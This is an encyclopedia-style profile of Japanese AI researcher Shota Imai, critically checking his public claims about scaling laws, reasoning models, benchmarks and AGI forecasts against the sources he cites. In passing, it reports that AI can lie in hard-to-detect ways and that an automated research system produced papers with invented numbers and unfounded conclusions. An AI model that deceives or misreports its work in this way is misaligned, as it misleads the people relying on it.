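# Shota Imai, Japanese AI researcher and explainer

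## Imai's career, books and audience

Shota Imai (今井翔太) is a Japanese AI researcher who explains new work in the field to the public through books, lectures, television and posts on X. He was born in Kanazawa in 1994 and received a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in March 2024. He founded a company called GenesisAI that July and became a visiting professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) in 2025. His best-known book, *How Generative AI Will Change the World* (生成AIで世界はこう変わる), came out in January 2024. Two ministries and the Diet, Japan's parliament, have since asked for his views.

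Imai's main subject is generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, the best-known example, and its rivals are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text. This training makes their answers fluent but doesn't ensure that they are true. In Recruit's careers guide for Japanese schools, *仕事がわかる！業界図鑑 特別編* (2024), Imai warned pupils that AI sometimes lies in ways that are hard to detect, and that nobody had yet found a technical fix.

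### From games to reinforcement learning

Imai came to AI from competitive gaming. In his slides for a June 2025 lecture at the Ministry of Finance, which share the title *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* with his book, he writes that he once ranked seventh in the world in games he does not name. He adds that competing at that level made him feel the limits of the human brain and turned him towards AI. This is broadly consistent with the motive he gave Recruit a year earlier, that he wanted to use AI to create astonishing things no human would think of.

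Imai specialises in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward instead of by having it copy examples. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to make the total of future rewards as large as possible on average. In textbooks, this total is usually written as G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Nobody has to show the agent the right move, so a program that learns Go this way can find moves no human player would have taught it. New strategies in Go are among the first examples Imai gives of AI solving problems that people had been unable to solve.

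His own research was mostly on a harder variant, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which JAIST (2025) singled out in a notice for one of his lectures. In this variant, several agents learn at the same time, so a tactic that wins today may lose once the opponents have adapted to it. When agents share a team reward, it is also hard to work out whose action earned it. Imai would probably recognise both problems from his time as a competitive gamer.

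Imai's own research findings in this field are harder to identify. His slides for the Ministry of Finance give his field and degree, but the works they list are books, a translation and some advisory work on publications, with no journal or conference papers. This matters a little when deciding how much weight to give his views. He is a trained specialist in reinforcement learning, but on most of the rest of AI, from protein design to the economics of chips, he is a well-informed reader of other people's research.

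Imai (2024) listed his fields as reinforcement learning, multi-agent reinforcement learning and LLMs in *生成AIの現在地と未来及び教育への影響*, slides for an expert panel at the education ministry. By June 2025, his listed fields no longer included multi-agent reinforcement learning but did include scientific discovery by AI.

Meanwhile the industry had moved towards Imai's field, reinforcement learning. By his account, developers early in the generative AI boom used it mainly for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. After its initial training on text, an LLM will continue an offensive passage as readily as a polite one, and rewarding better replies helps to correct this. From 2024 developers used the same method to improve the models' core abilities, above all reasoning and long-range planning. Imai calls this the last piece on the way to artificial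 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary widely, so whether a forecast looks right can depend on the definition used. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

### The Matsuo Lab

Imai earned his doctorate in the laboratory of Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in the university's Department of Technology Management for Innovation. Few academics in Japanese AI are as well known outside the university. Matsuo has advised several government committees on technology policy, joined the board of the investment group SoftBank as a non-executive director in 2019, and belongs to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He also urges his students to start companies, some of which have gone public.

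Matsuo Lab is more than a research group. The website menu, as it appears on the student profile page *Ayato Miya*, lists start-ups, joint research with companies and endowed chairs alongside fundamental research and lectures. Imai founded a company four months after receiving the doctorate, which is close to what Matsuo encourages.

Publishers use Matsuo's name to promote books. Toyo Keizai advertised Noguchi's business book *How AI & the Humanities Work Together in the ChatGPT Era* (2023) by saying that Matsuo, "Japan's leading AI researcher", recommended it. Imai describes his own teacher, "Professor M", in nearly the same words, though on a slide about experts whose predictions went wrong. Imai was a first-time author and still a doctoral student in January 2024. The lab's name gave him some of the credibility that older academics get from a long list of publications, and it very likely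 helped him find an audience.

### His posts since 2024

Profiles that call Imai a member of the Matsuo Lab are out of date. Recruit used that description in the school guide, dated 1 April 2024, but noted that titles were those held at the time of interview. He had finished his doctorate in March 2024.

Imai stayed connected to the lab after he graduated, and he seems to have still been teaching there in mid-2025. His June 2025 slides list an AI seminar he taught from 2020 to 2022 at the lab's summer school for *kosen*, technical colleges that students enter at about fifteen. For the lab's course on deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks), he gives a starting year of 2020 and no end year, so he was presumably still teaching it. He also lists a 2025 course called AI Business Insights under an endowed chair in AI management at the university, probably the Chair for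 AI Business Transformation that appears on the lab's own site.

As president and chief executive of GenesisAI, Imai may have a business interest in how the public and the government see AI. He does not describe the company's products or customers in the June 2025 slides. In August 2024, a month after founding the firm, he told the education ministry's panel that he was speaking as a researcher and not as a company representative. He added that he would try to be even-handed because several of the people and firms behind the research he cited were in the room.

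Imai then became a visiting professor at JAIST, a national graduate university in Nomi, in his home prefecture of Ishikawa. JAIST had invited him to lecture on 14 February 2025 at a symposium run by its support programmes for doctoral students. In its notice, it introduced him as the head of GenesisAI and mentioned no position at the university. By June he was putting "visiting professor" above his company title on the first page of his slides, so JAIST probably appointed him between February and June.

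The most recent description is less specific. Forbes JAPAN's *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」*, a magazine piece that went online on 6 November 2026, introduces him as a 32-year-old researcher at the leading edge of academic AI research. That fits a professorship better than a company presidency, but it does not show whether he still holds both positions.

### Books and translations

*How Generative AI Will Change the World* went on sale on 7 January 2024 in SB Shinsho, a series from the publisher SB Creative. A *shinsho* is a small, cheap paperback on a serious subject for general readers. This one has 256 pages, costs 990 yen, and covers both the technology and its consequences for work and creative life.

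IEICE, the professional society for Japan's electronics and communications engineers, recommended the book to students in a 2025 review, *生成AIとの付き合い方を考える*. The review begins with people who have heard of ChatGPT and perhaps tried it, and asks whether they find the technology frightening or wonderful. It adds that some students may suspect there is no longer much point in studying, since an AI will answer any question they have. Such a book is useful to readers like these, who need some idea of what a model can do but don't need to know how to build one.

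Imai's other books are for narrower audiences. He co-wrote the third edition of the official textbook for the G-test (G検定), a Japan Deep Learning Association exam for people who will use AI at work without necessarily programming it. He also contributed to *AI White Paper 2022* (AI白書2022), a survey by Kadokawa ASCII Research Laboratories for readers who follow the industry.

The most technical book Imai worked on is the Japanese translation of *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the standard textbook in his field. It starts with simple choices between gambles and builds up to the methods behind game-playing programs. He also worked on a book about ChatGPT for general readers. All of these books were in print by August 2024, when he listed them for the education ministry.

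Since then he has mostly advised or assisted on other people's publications. His June 2025 list adds two of these: the government's 2024 white paper on information and communications, and the March 2025 issue of *Newton*, a popular science magazine.

### How many people he reaches

The figure of 100,000 copies for *How Generative AI Will Change the World*, which appears in accounts of Imai's audience, comes from his own June 2025 slides. He also calls it the best-selling book at the University of Tokyo, but does not say over what period or in which shop. Japanese publishers often count copies printed, which can be well above copies sold, and he does not make clear which he means. Even if sales were much lower, the readership is large for a researcher's first general book, and he reached the 100,000 figure within eighteen months of publication.

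The second number is more than 10,000 people in AI education. Imai's verb for his role is closer to "was involved in" than to "taught". The total includes the Matsuo Lab's courses and guest lectures at other universities, among them Nagoya University and the University of Electro-Communications, and he may well have been one of several lecturers on the larger courses. The figure is best read as the number of students who took courses he had a part in.

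Imai's handle on X is @ImAI_Eruel, a play on his surname, which ends in "AI". He included it on his introductory slide for the education ministry. In the June 2025 slides he gives numbers for his readers and students but not his followers, so the size of the audience he reaches most directly remains unclear.

Television gives him a wider audience than any of these, though only for minutes at a time. In May 2024 he appeared on Nippon TV's *Kazlaser to Manabu* (カズレーザーと学ぶ。), a programme on which a comedian learns from experts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best at what looked like a small fraction of the cost, and Imai was on air explaining it the day the chipmaker Nvidia's share price collapsed. A producer with a few hours' notice needs someone who already knows the research and can explain it in ordinary words, and there are probably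 few such people available.

Imai also holds public conversations with people from outside the field. In February 2024 he talked with the novelist Rie Qudan, a winner of the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new fiction writers. That June he appeared with Takeshi Okada, a former coach of Japan's national football team, at an event held by the software company Atlassian. He also lectured at a Toyota research institute, alongside former Toyota chairman Takeshi Uchiyamada, on how to live in the age of generative AI.

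The November 2026 dialogue belongs to this series. Forbes JAPAN brought Imai together for the first time with Toh EnJoe, another Akutagawa winner, who oversaw the story and wrote scripts for a new television version of *Ghost in the Shell* (攻殻機動隊). Both men are devoted to the original manga, which is set in a future where people have machine bodies and can connect their brains to a network. They discussed AI, creative work and *Ghost in the Shell*, and the magazine ran the piece in its technology section with the tag "books".

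## How he explains AI research

Imai usually reduces a piece of research to one rule or one striking result, then tells his audience what it means for them. This works well in a book, where he has room to explain, but on a lecture slide he has only a few lines and tends to leave out qualifications.

### The 2024 book

*How Generative AI Will Change the World* covers three of the main technologies behind generative AI. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the output is right. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, calculates how much each word in a passage should influence the interpretation of the others. Diffusion models make pictures. Developers add noise to huge numbers of images and train a network to remove it, and the trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

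Keita Takahashi of Nagoya University, who reviewed the book for IEICE, reports that Imai explains all three without difficult theory or mathematics. Takahashi found the explanations easy to follow and technically accurate throughout, and attributes this partly to Imai's own research in the field. Takahashi recommends the book both to complete beginners and to people who know a little and want to study further. The chapters on society draw on recent academic surveys and cover programming, customer service, art, medicine and other fields. Takahashi ends the review by asking how readers would feel if they learned that an AI had written it, a question the book also discusses.

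That is a favorable report from a qualified reader, though a one-page recommendation to students was unlikely to discuss weak chapters. Shigeoka (2024), in *Reading Notes*, got something else from the book. Shigeoka bought it to learn how a Matsuo Lab researcher thinks, and wrote nothing in the notes about transformers, but copied out advice from the book's dialogue between Imai and Matsuo that the winning pattern in a strategy game is usually to do something extreme, and that this works in ordinary life too.

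Imai's posts on X are hard to find outside the platform, so the best record of how he explains particular papers is his June 2025 lecture at the Ministry of Finance, where he names many of his sources on the slides.

### Scaling laws

Imai begins his account of AI's progress by comparing it with human abilities. He says AI could not talk properly until about 2017, was as clever as a kindergarten child in 2019, and reached the level of a human researcher or higher between 2023 and 2025. He attributes this mainly to training AI on a larger scale, with researchers' ingenuity also playing some part.

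The ladder rests on the scaling law, the measured pattern that a model's error falls as data, computation and model size grow. In Imai's version, increasing all three improves performance "without limit" (無限に) along a power law. He concludes that AI performance may depend mostly on how much money one can spend on them, and that difficult theory and clever algorithms may not matter much. Explaining it in terms of money is effective for an audience at a finance ministry.

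His source is Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. When data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

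L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. If the number of parameters, N, grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a cut of about 16%. Doubling N cuts the loss by about 5%.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and about 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.74 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%, and 2.30 to about 10%. That improvement takes ten times the parameters, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many. If developers instead increase total computation and divide it in the best way, the exponent is only about 0.050, and ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as diminishing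 returns, with each doubling of model or dataset size lowering the loss by only a few percent.

These findings do not support the phrase "without limit". Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve at the upper end of their range, but they wrote that performance must eventually flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The formula implies that the loss approaches zero as N grows, so it must fail at some point, because language is partly unpredictable and no model of any size can predict every next word with certainty.

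The three ingredients also have to grow together. In the experiments, a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid losing performance, and adding parameters without adding data led to smaller and smaller improvements. Imai quotes David Silver, a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that good human-made data has already run out. On another slide, Imai mentions that scaling at the training stage has slowed. These points form the main objection to his rule, but he does not connect them to it.

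A larger gap lies between loss and ability. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 10% where a smaller model gave 6% produces better text, but no one can tell from that number alone whether it can prove a theorem or design a drug. Imai goes straight from the loss curve to the claim that scaling and longer thinking can solve most problems of intelligence. No settled theory links loss to ability either. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear even why the loss follows a power law.

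Imai's claim about clever algorithms has better support, at least in a narrow sense. Kaplan and colleagues varied the proportions of their networks from deep and thin to shallow and wide. When the total number of parameters stayed the same, a 40-fold change in those proportions changed the loss only slightly. So among transformers, size matters far more than shape. But the transformer was itself a clever idea, and an experiment on transformers of different shapes can't show that the next such idea will be unimportant. Imai does qualify this claim with "may", but he doesn't qualify his statement about unlimited performance that way.

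### Longer thinking and reinforcement learning

Imai's second rule is inference-time scaling, which means getting better answers by letting a trained model compute for longer before it replies, in practice by writing out more intermediate steps. Here too he tells his audience that performance rises without limit. On that slide he cites Kaplan and colleagues and his own book, both published before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Kaplan and colleagues studied training, so their curves are not evidence about inference-time scaling.

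Imai describes a shift from generative AI that knows a lot to generative AI that thinks carefully. Earlier models failed at problems that needed reasoning, and he notes that larger training runs alone might never have fixed this. From late 2024, OpenAI and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make their o-series and R1 models reason at greater length.

In this kind of training, a model can make many attempts at a mathematics problem while a program checks the final answers. The training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely next time. Going back over earlier steps often corrects a wrong answer, so a model that does this gets more reward and learns to do it more often.

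Imai explains the effect with an anecdote. During training, he writes, a model suddenly outputs "wait, wait, I've got it!" and its reasoning improves abruptly. He calls this the "aha moment" and cites DeepSeek's paper on R1. The story suits a lecture because the experience is familiar, but it makes the process sound like a person's flash of insight and leaves out the reward that makes the habit grow. Imai also gives no measurements of how abrupt the improvement was, an odd omission for a reinforcement learning specialist who could explain it better than most.

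He explains more carefully why DeepSeek-R1 caused such a shock. Besides the model's performance and low cost, he points to DeepSeek's openness. The company published its method and let anyone adapt the model and use it commercially. He presents the low cost as something researchers hoped for and investors feared, based on what people believed o1 had cost. To convey the size of Nvidia's one-day loss in market value, 90 trillion yen, he compares it to the value of two Toyotas.

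AI research later moved in the direction he described. In July 2025, a month after the lecture, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced an experimental model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, thought the interesting part was that OpenAI had apparently combined general reinforcement learning, not specific to mathematics, with more computation at the time of answering. Imai had put those two methods at the centre of his account. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented longer thinking as a built-in part of the company's main product, which answers some requests at once and reasons at length about others.

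### The o3 mathematics score

Imai writes that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 became able to solve "many" of a set of problems by top-level mathematicians that most people could not solve in any amount of time. On another slide, he attributes the problems to winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and claims that people cannot solve even one of them in months.

The date and description fit FrontierMath, a test that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems and that o3 scored 25.2% on 20 December. Earlier models had solved hardly any, so this was a large jump. But few listeners would guess from "many" that o3 still left about three-quarters of the problems unsolved.

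The problems also varied more in difficulty than Imai suggests. The easiest quarter were close to Olympiad level, while the hardest quarter would typically need an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. Most people could indeed not solve one in months, but that is not true of everyone, since mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers.

Later tests made the result look weaker. Epoch AI published its test of o3 on 18 April 2025, and Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the two scores may come from different sets of problems, 180 in one version of the test and 290 in another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, added that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that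 every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. The December score may well have been genuine, although the public never got to use the system that achieved it.

OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, but this became public only on the day it announced the score. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its agreement required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and concedes that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known the details. The funding does not make the score wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to later tests.

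Others shared Imai's first reaction. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalls being "really freaked out" by the 25%, and reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician was also shocked and expected o3 to win Olympiad gold easily. The writer later decided that they had both read too much into the score, partly because o3-mini, a smaller model that the public could try, scored 20% on the same test but didn't seem nearly that good.

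But Imai kept the first reaction, even though the April results and the funding news were public by his June lecture. His slide is headed "end of 2024" and still labeled "New", so he probably reused it from an earlier talk without rechecking it.

### Agents and AlphaEvolve

The last step in Imai's account is the AI agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps on its own to finish a task. He says ordinary generative AI produces one output per instruction, while an agent keeps working. An agent asked to research a company's shares, for example, opens a browser and office programs to do it. A user can send a request to Devin, an agent that writes software, through the workplace chat program Slack, and ten minutes later Devin has built and published a website.

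His most advanced example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier, in May 2025. Imai describes it as a combination of generative AI and evolutionary computation. The language model writes many variants of a program, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The results he lists are a new method for multiplying matrices, solutions to open mathematical problems, better scheduling of work in Google's data centres, improvements to chip design and a new way to optimise generative AI itself.

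Imai doesn't mention that the method works only when a computer can score each attempt automatically. This is easy for data-centre schedules and matrix multiplication, but a treatment for a disease has to be tested on cells, then animals, then people. The omission matters because he uses results like these to argue that AI could eventually solve most of the problems humanity has failed to solve, including intractable diseases and ageing.

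He concludes from the same list that AI is entering a loop in which its own research findings improve AI. The examples support this, since better chips, schedules and training methods all contribute to the next model. But he gives no figures for the size of the gains, so it is unclear whether the loop is closer to saving one percent a year or to doubling the speed of research.

In one of his more original slides, Imai argues that capable agents may disappoint at first because people built the world for people. Stairs and doors suit human bodies, so engineers have to give robots a human shape. PDFs full of diagrams suit human eyes, and language models handle them badly. Many office procedures need a person to step in halfway, which stops an agent from finishing the job. He wants to rebuild all of this around AI. The argument also qualifies his account of scaling, because a larger model does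 not change an office procedure.

By 2026, agents had gone well beyond anything in the lecture. MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI used an in-house model and about 10,000 agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The work took days and cost several million dollars. Two mathematicians had spent a year on the problem with publicly available models without fully solving it. Imai's remark that AI performance depends on how much one can pay looks more accurate after this result than it did in 2025. So does his general optimism about mathematics, although o3 was poor evidence for that optimism.

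The mathematician Hokuto Konno expects people to remember 2026 as the year AI's effect on mathematics crossed a threshold. In *AIについての追記* (2026), a note for prospective graduate students at the University of Tokyo, Konno writes that simply putting an old question to an AI can now produce a new result, because so many old questions have not yet been tried. But Konno sees little meaning in accumulating correct theorems that no human understands. Imai measures progress by problems solved, so this objection would apply to his account however well the models perform.

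### Amodei's 150 years

In the lecture, Imai cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In Imai's summary, Amodei predicts that people will very probably live to about 150 "in another 5 to 10 years" (あと5~10年で), that treatments for mental illness will arrive, and that it will be possible to wipe out infectious diseases and cancer.

Amodei counts the years differently in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He starts "the 5-10 year clock" when powerful AI arrives, by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says this could happen as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and then sets the question of timing aside. Later he gives a range of 7 to 12 years from the time of writing, which he ties to an aggressive timeline for AI.

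Amodei's forecast depends on when powerful AI arrives, but Imai turns it into fixed dates by counting from the lecture. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, Amodei's range would be 2031 to 2036, close to Imai's 2030 to 2035. If it arrived in 2040, Amodei's range would move to 2045 to 2050, but Imai's would not change.

Imai also makes the forecast sound more certain than Amodei does, with the phrase "very probably." Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes Amodei's passage on lifespan. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so Amodei considers it "on trend" for a century of progress, compressed into a shorter period, to double it again to 150. He is extrapolating from one earlier doubling, and he expects the list that includes this forecast to prove wrong in its details. Nobody alive today can turn 150 within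 ten years, so the forecast can only be about the treatments that would make such a long life possible.

Imai reports the reasoning behind the forecast more faithfully. He conveys Amodei's arguments that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and that a small number of breakthroughs drive much of the field, using the COVID vaccine to illustrate the second. He leaves out Amodei's long discussion of what would slow things down, such as experiments on animals and people that take years and cannot all run at once. Amodei expects these delays to rule out a century of progress in a single year, however clever the AI.

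Imai leaves out those limits and instead gives his audience Amodei's credentials, a physics doctorate from Princeton and research at Stanford's medical school. He tells them that this is an honest forecast from a trained scientist, quite different from the talk of a chief executive who has only fame and money. The credentials are relevant, and Amodei himself mentions having worked in biology and neuroscience. But Amodei also warns that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong", and Imai's audience would have needed that warning to judge the forecast.

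## His forecasts of AGI and his views of its risks

Imai made his best-documented forecasts on 8 August 2024, at an online meeting of an education ministry panel. The agenda, MEXT's *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関する検討会議 第2回 議事次第* (2024), lists him first, before Adobe, Google and Microsoft. He told the panel what he expected AI to do within about five years, and warned that researchers who forecast further ahead are not being quite honest. He pointed out that hardly anyone in 2020 could have predicted the generative AI boom three years later.

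In June 2025 he told the Ministry of Finance that two of his three forecasts had nearly come true within about a month.

### The three forecasts

Imai forecast that AI would surpass people in almost every white-collar ability, and that LLMs would know as much as a person with a doctorate in every field. He based this on the scaling law and on agents that combine tools. He expected AI to do much of physical labour too, because researchers were already preparing large training runs for robots. He also expected several institutions to start projects to automate research, and much of the work to become automatic in fields like computer science and mathematics, where everything happens on a computer.

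His 2025 summary differs slightly. Imai described the white-collar forecast as AI reaching the level of a doctorate holder and left out the claim that it would surpass people at almost everything. In the research forecast, he changed "a considerable part" (相当部分) to "most" (大半). The first change makes success easier to claim and the second makes it harder, so he was probably just paraphrasing. He also cited the original document, which is public.

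### Whether o1 fulfilled the white-collar forecast

Imai's evidence for the white-collar forecast is OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, which he describes as exceeding the level of a doctorate holder. He is probably referring to GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry that he had explained to the education ministry's panel. People with doctorates score about 65% in their own field, and people from other fields score 34% even with unlimited internet access. The best models of August 2024 scored in the high 50s, so they were already within ten points of the experts when he made his forecast.

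By OpenAI's figures, o1 was the first model to beat such experts on GPQA. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a person with a doctorate in all respects. GPQA covers three sciences, and each question has a known answer, so it doesn't test whether a model could negotiate, manage a project or decide which question is worth asking. Imai's forecast covered almost all white-collar abilities. The part about knowledge came close to being true within a month, but the part about abilities did not.

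The panel received a written objection to this forecast before its third meeting, on 3 September. *第2回までの議論についてのコメント* (MEXT, 2024) argues that AI does not find problems for itself or see what is essential in them, and cannot create new knowledge by connecting distant fields. As evidence, it notes that ChatGPT could get wrong whether a half or a third is larger. The comment is unsigned, but the writer was probably Mutsumi Imai, a cognitive scientist at Keio University who shares Shota Imai's surname. Her slides for the same meeting (MEXT, 2024) make the same case for "living knowledge" and the intuition to see what matters.

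That example is now unconvincing, and after the mathematical results of 2026 it is hard to argue that AI can't create new knowledge. Later tests of AI research give more support to the point about finding problems.

### The AI Scientist

Imai cites The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, as evidence for his research forecast. The system proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results, and writes a paper. Imai dates it to 14 August 2024, six days after his talk, and says that it automated most of the research process.

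Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to reduce the energy use of a simple program that recommends films. They had to give it a working experiment in a special format and two ideas to start from, which limits how much of the process it automates. The system then generated ten ideas of its own. It labelled some well-known methods as novel, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data.

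Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy but used more computation. The papers cited a median of five sources, several contained invented numbers, and some still had placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work, and they considered the system a major step.

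The AI Scientist automated most of the steps of research, but not well enough for anyone to rely on the results. Imai counts the automated steps but doesn't mention quality. He also tells his audience that a top AI conference had just accepted an AI-written paper. He almost certainly meant the paper by the system's second version that passed review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

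The second version still did poorly in a 2026 comparison by the developers of a competing system. In their paper, *ScientistOne*, an automated reviewer accepted none of the second version's 15 papers, which averaged 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness. This is weak evidence on its own, because the developers had an interest in the result and the reviewer was an AI. But the pattern of readable papers with unsound methods matches what Beel and colleagues found by hand.

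Newer agents had similar trouble with open-ended work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers who had each written a paper of their own used AI conferences' six-point scale to review what agents had produced. One gave the agents' paper a 2 and the other a 1, and both rejected the work as poorly motivated, unoriginal and very hard to read. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no usable signal existed.

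### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

The research forecast now looks good in its original, more modest form. AI agents can find mathematical proofs that people had failed to find for decades. There is also evidence from AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

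That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But even if the low figures are right, AI seems to have been doing some useful part of the research.

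"Most" is harder to defend, because choosing what to study is part of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't check the answers to tasks like these, which makes it harder to train models for them.

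The same results count against Imai's white-collar forecast as he first worded it, which was that AI would surpass people in almost all white-collar abilities. It had not done so by November 2026, though he gave it until August 2029.

His forecast about physical labour is the furthest from being settled. In August 2024 Imai said that robots struggled even to skip or use chopsticks unless engineers built them for the task. He reported that some researchers blamed a lack of data, which larger training runs could fix, while others thought present neural networks could never do such tasks. In 2025 he called this forecast a little difficult but said there had been considerable progress during 2024. In his slides he promised details later, but then mentioned robot control only in a list and gave no results. A good demonstration by a robot would not be enough to confirm the forecast, since much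 physical labour takes place in kitchens, hospitals and building sites that are all laid out differently.

### His rule about AI forecasts

Imai says that, in his experience, AI researchers almost always predict correctly what will happen but expect it too late. If a researcher predicts something in ten years, he says, his audience should expect it in three. The main exception he gives is human-like movement by real robots. He asks his listeners to apply the rule to him too, and to assume that everything in the lecture will happen sooner and on a larger scale than he says.

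He gives four examples:

- Tomaso Poggio of MIT said in 2014 that AI would need at least 20 years to understand the content of images. Imai says that it partly did so in 2015.
- Max Tegmark, also of MIT, listed jobs in 2020 that seemed relatively safe from automation, including teacher, doctor, lawyer and artist. Imai says that more than half were among the most affected after 2022.
- Matsuo, his own teacher, expected AI to understand language by about 2025. ChatGPT nearly did so in 2022.
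- The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AI to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, by 2029. Imai says that AI had in effect passed it by 2024.

These are real misses, but they can't support a figure of almost 100%. Poggio's date was 2034 and Kurzweil's was 2029, so by June 2025 AI could have proved these forecasts too cautious by getting there early, but it could not yet have proved them too optimistic. A list of forecasts whose dates are still in the future will therefore always seem to support Imai's rule. Tegmark gave no date, and AI can affect a job without doing it.

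Forecasts that predicted advances too early are also easy to find. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Imai calls Hinton the god of AI research and quotes him at length, but leaves this forecast out. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), Musk said in May 2024 that AGI would come the next year. This forecast counts for less because Musk runs companies and is not a researcher.

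Surveys give Imai some support. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Researchers had clearly been surprised by the speed of progress. But the shift doesn't show that machines will reach this level sooner than researchers now expect, so the survey doesn't justify changing 2047 to 2031.

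The rule also fails on Imai's own forecast for white-collar work. If ten years means three, his five years means eighteen months, so AI should have surpassed people at almost all white-collar work by February 2026, but it still had not by November 2026.

### Month-long tasks

Imai's most precise date comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Imai reports that this horizon was doubling every seven months, and that between 2028 and 2031 AI might automate complex tasks that take a person a month of working time.

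The middle of that range is easy to work out. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about one hour, and a working month is about 167 hours. Getting from 1 to 167 takes log₂(167), or about 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 52 months, until the middle of 2029.

Progress was faster than that. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At seven months per doubling, the horizon in November 2026 would have been only seven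 or eight hours.

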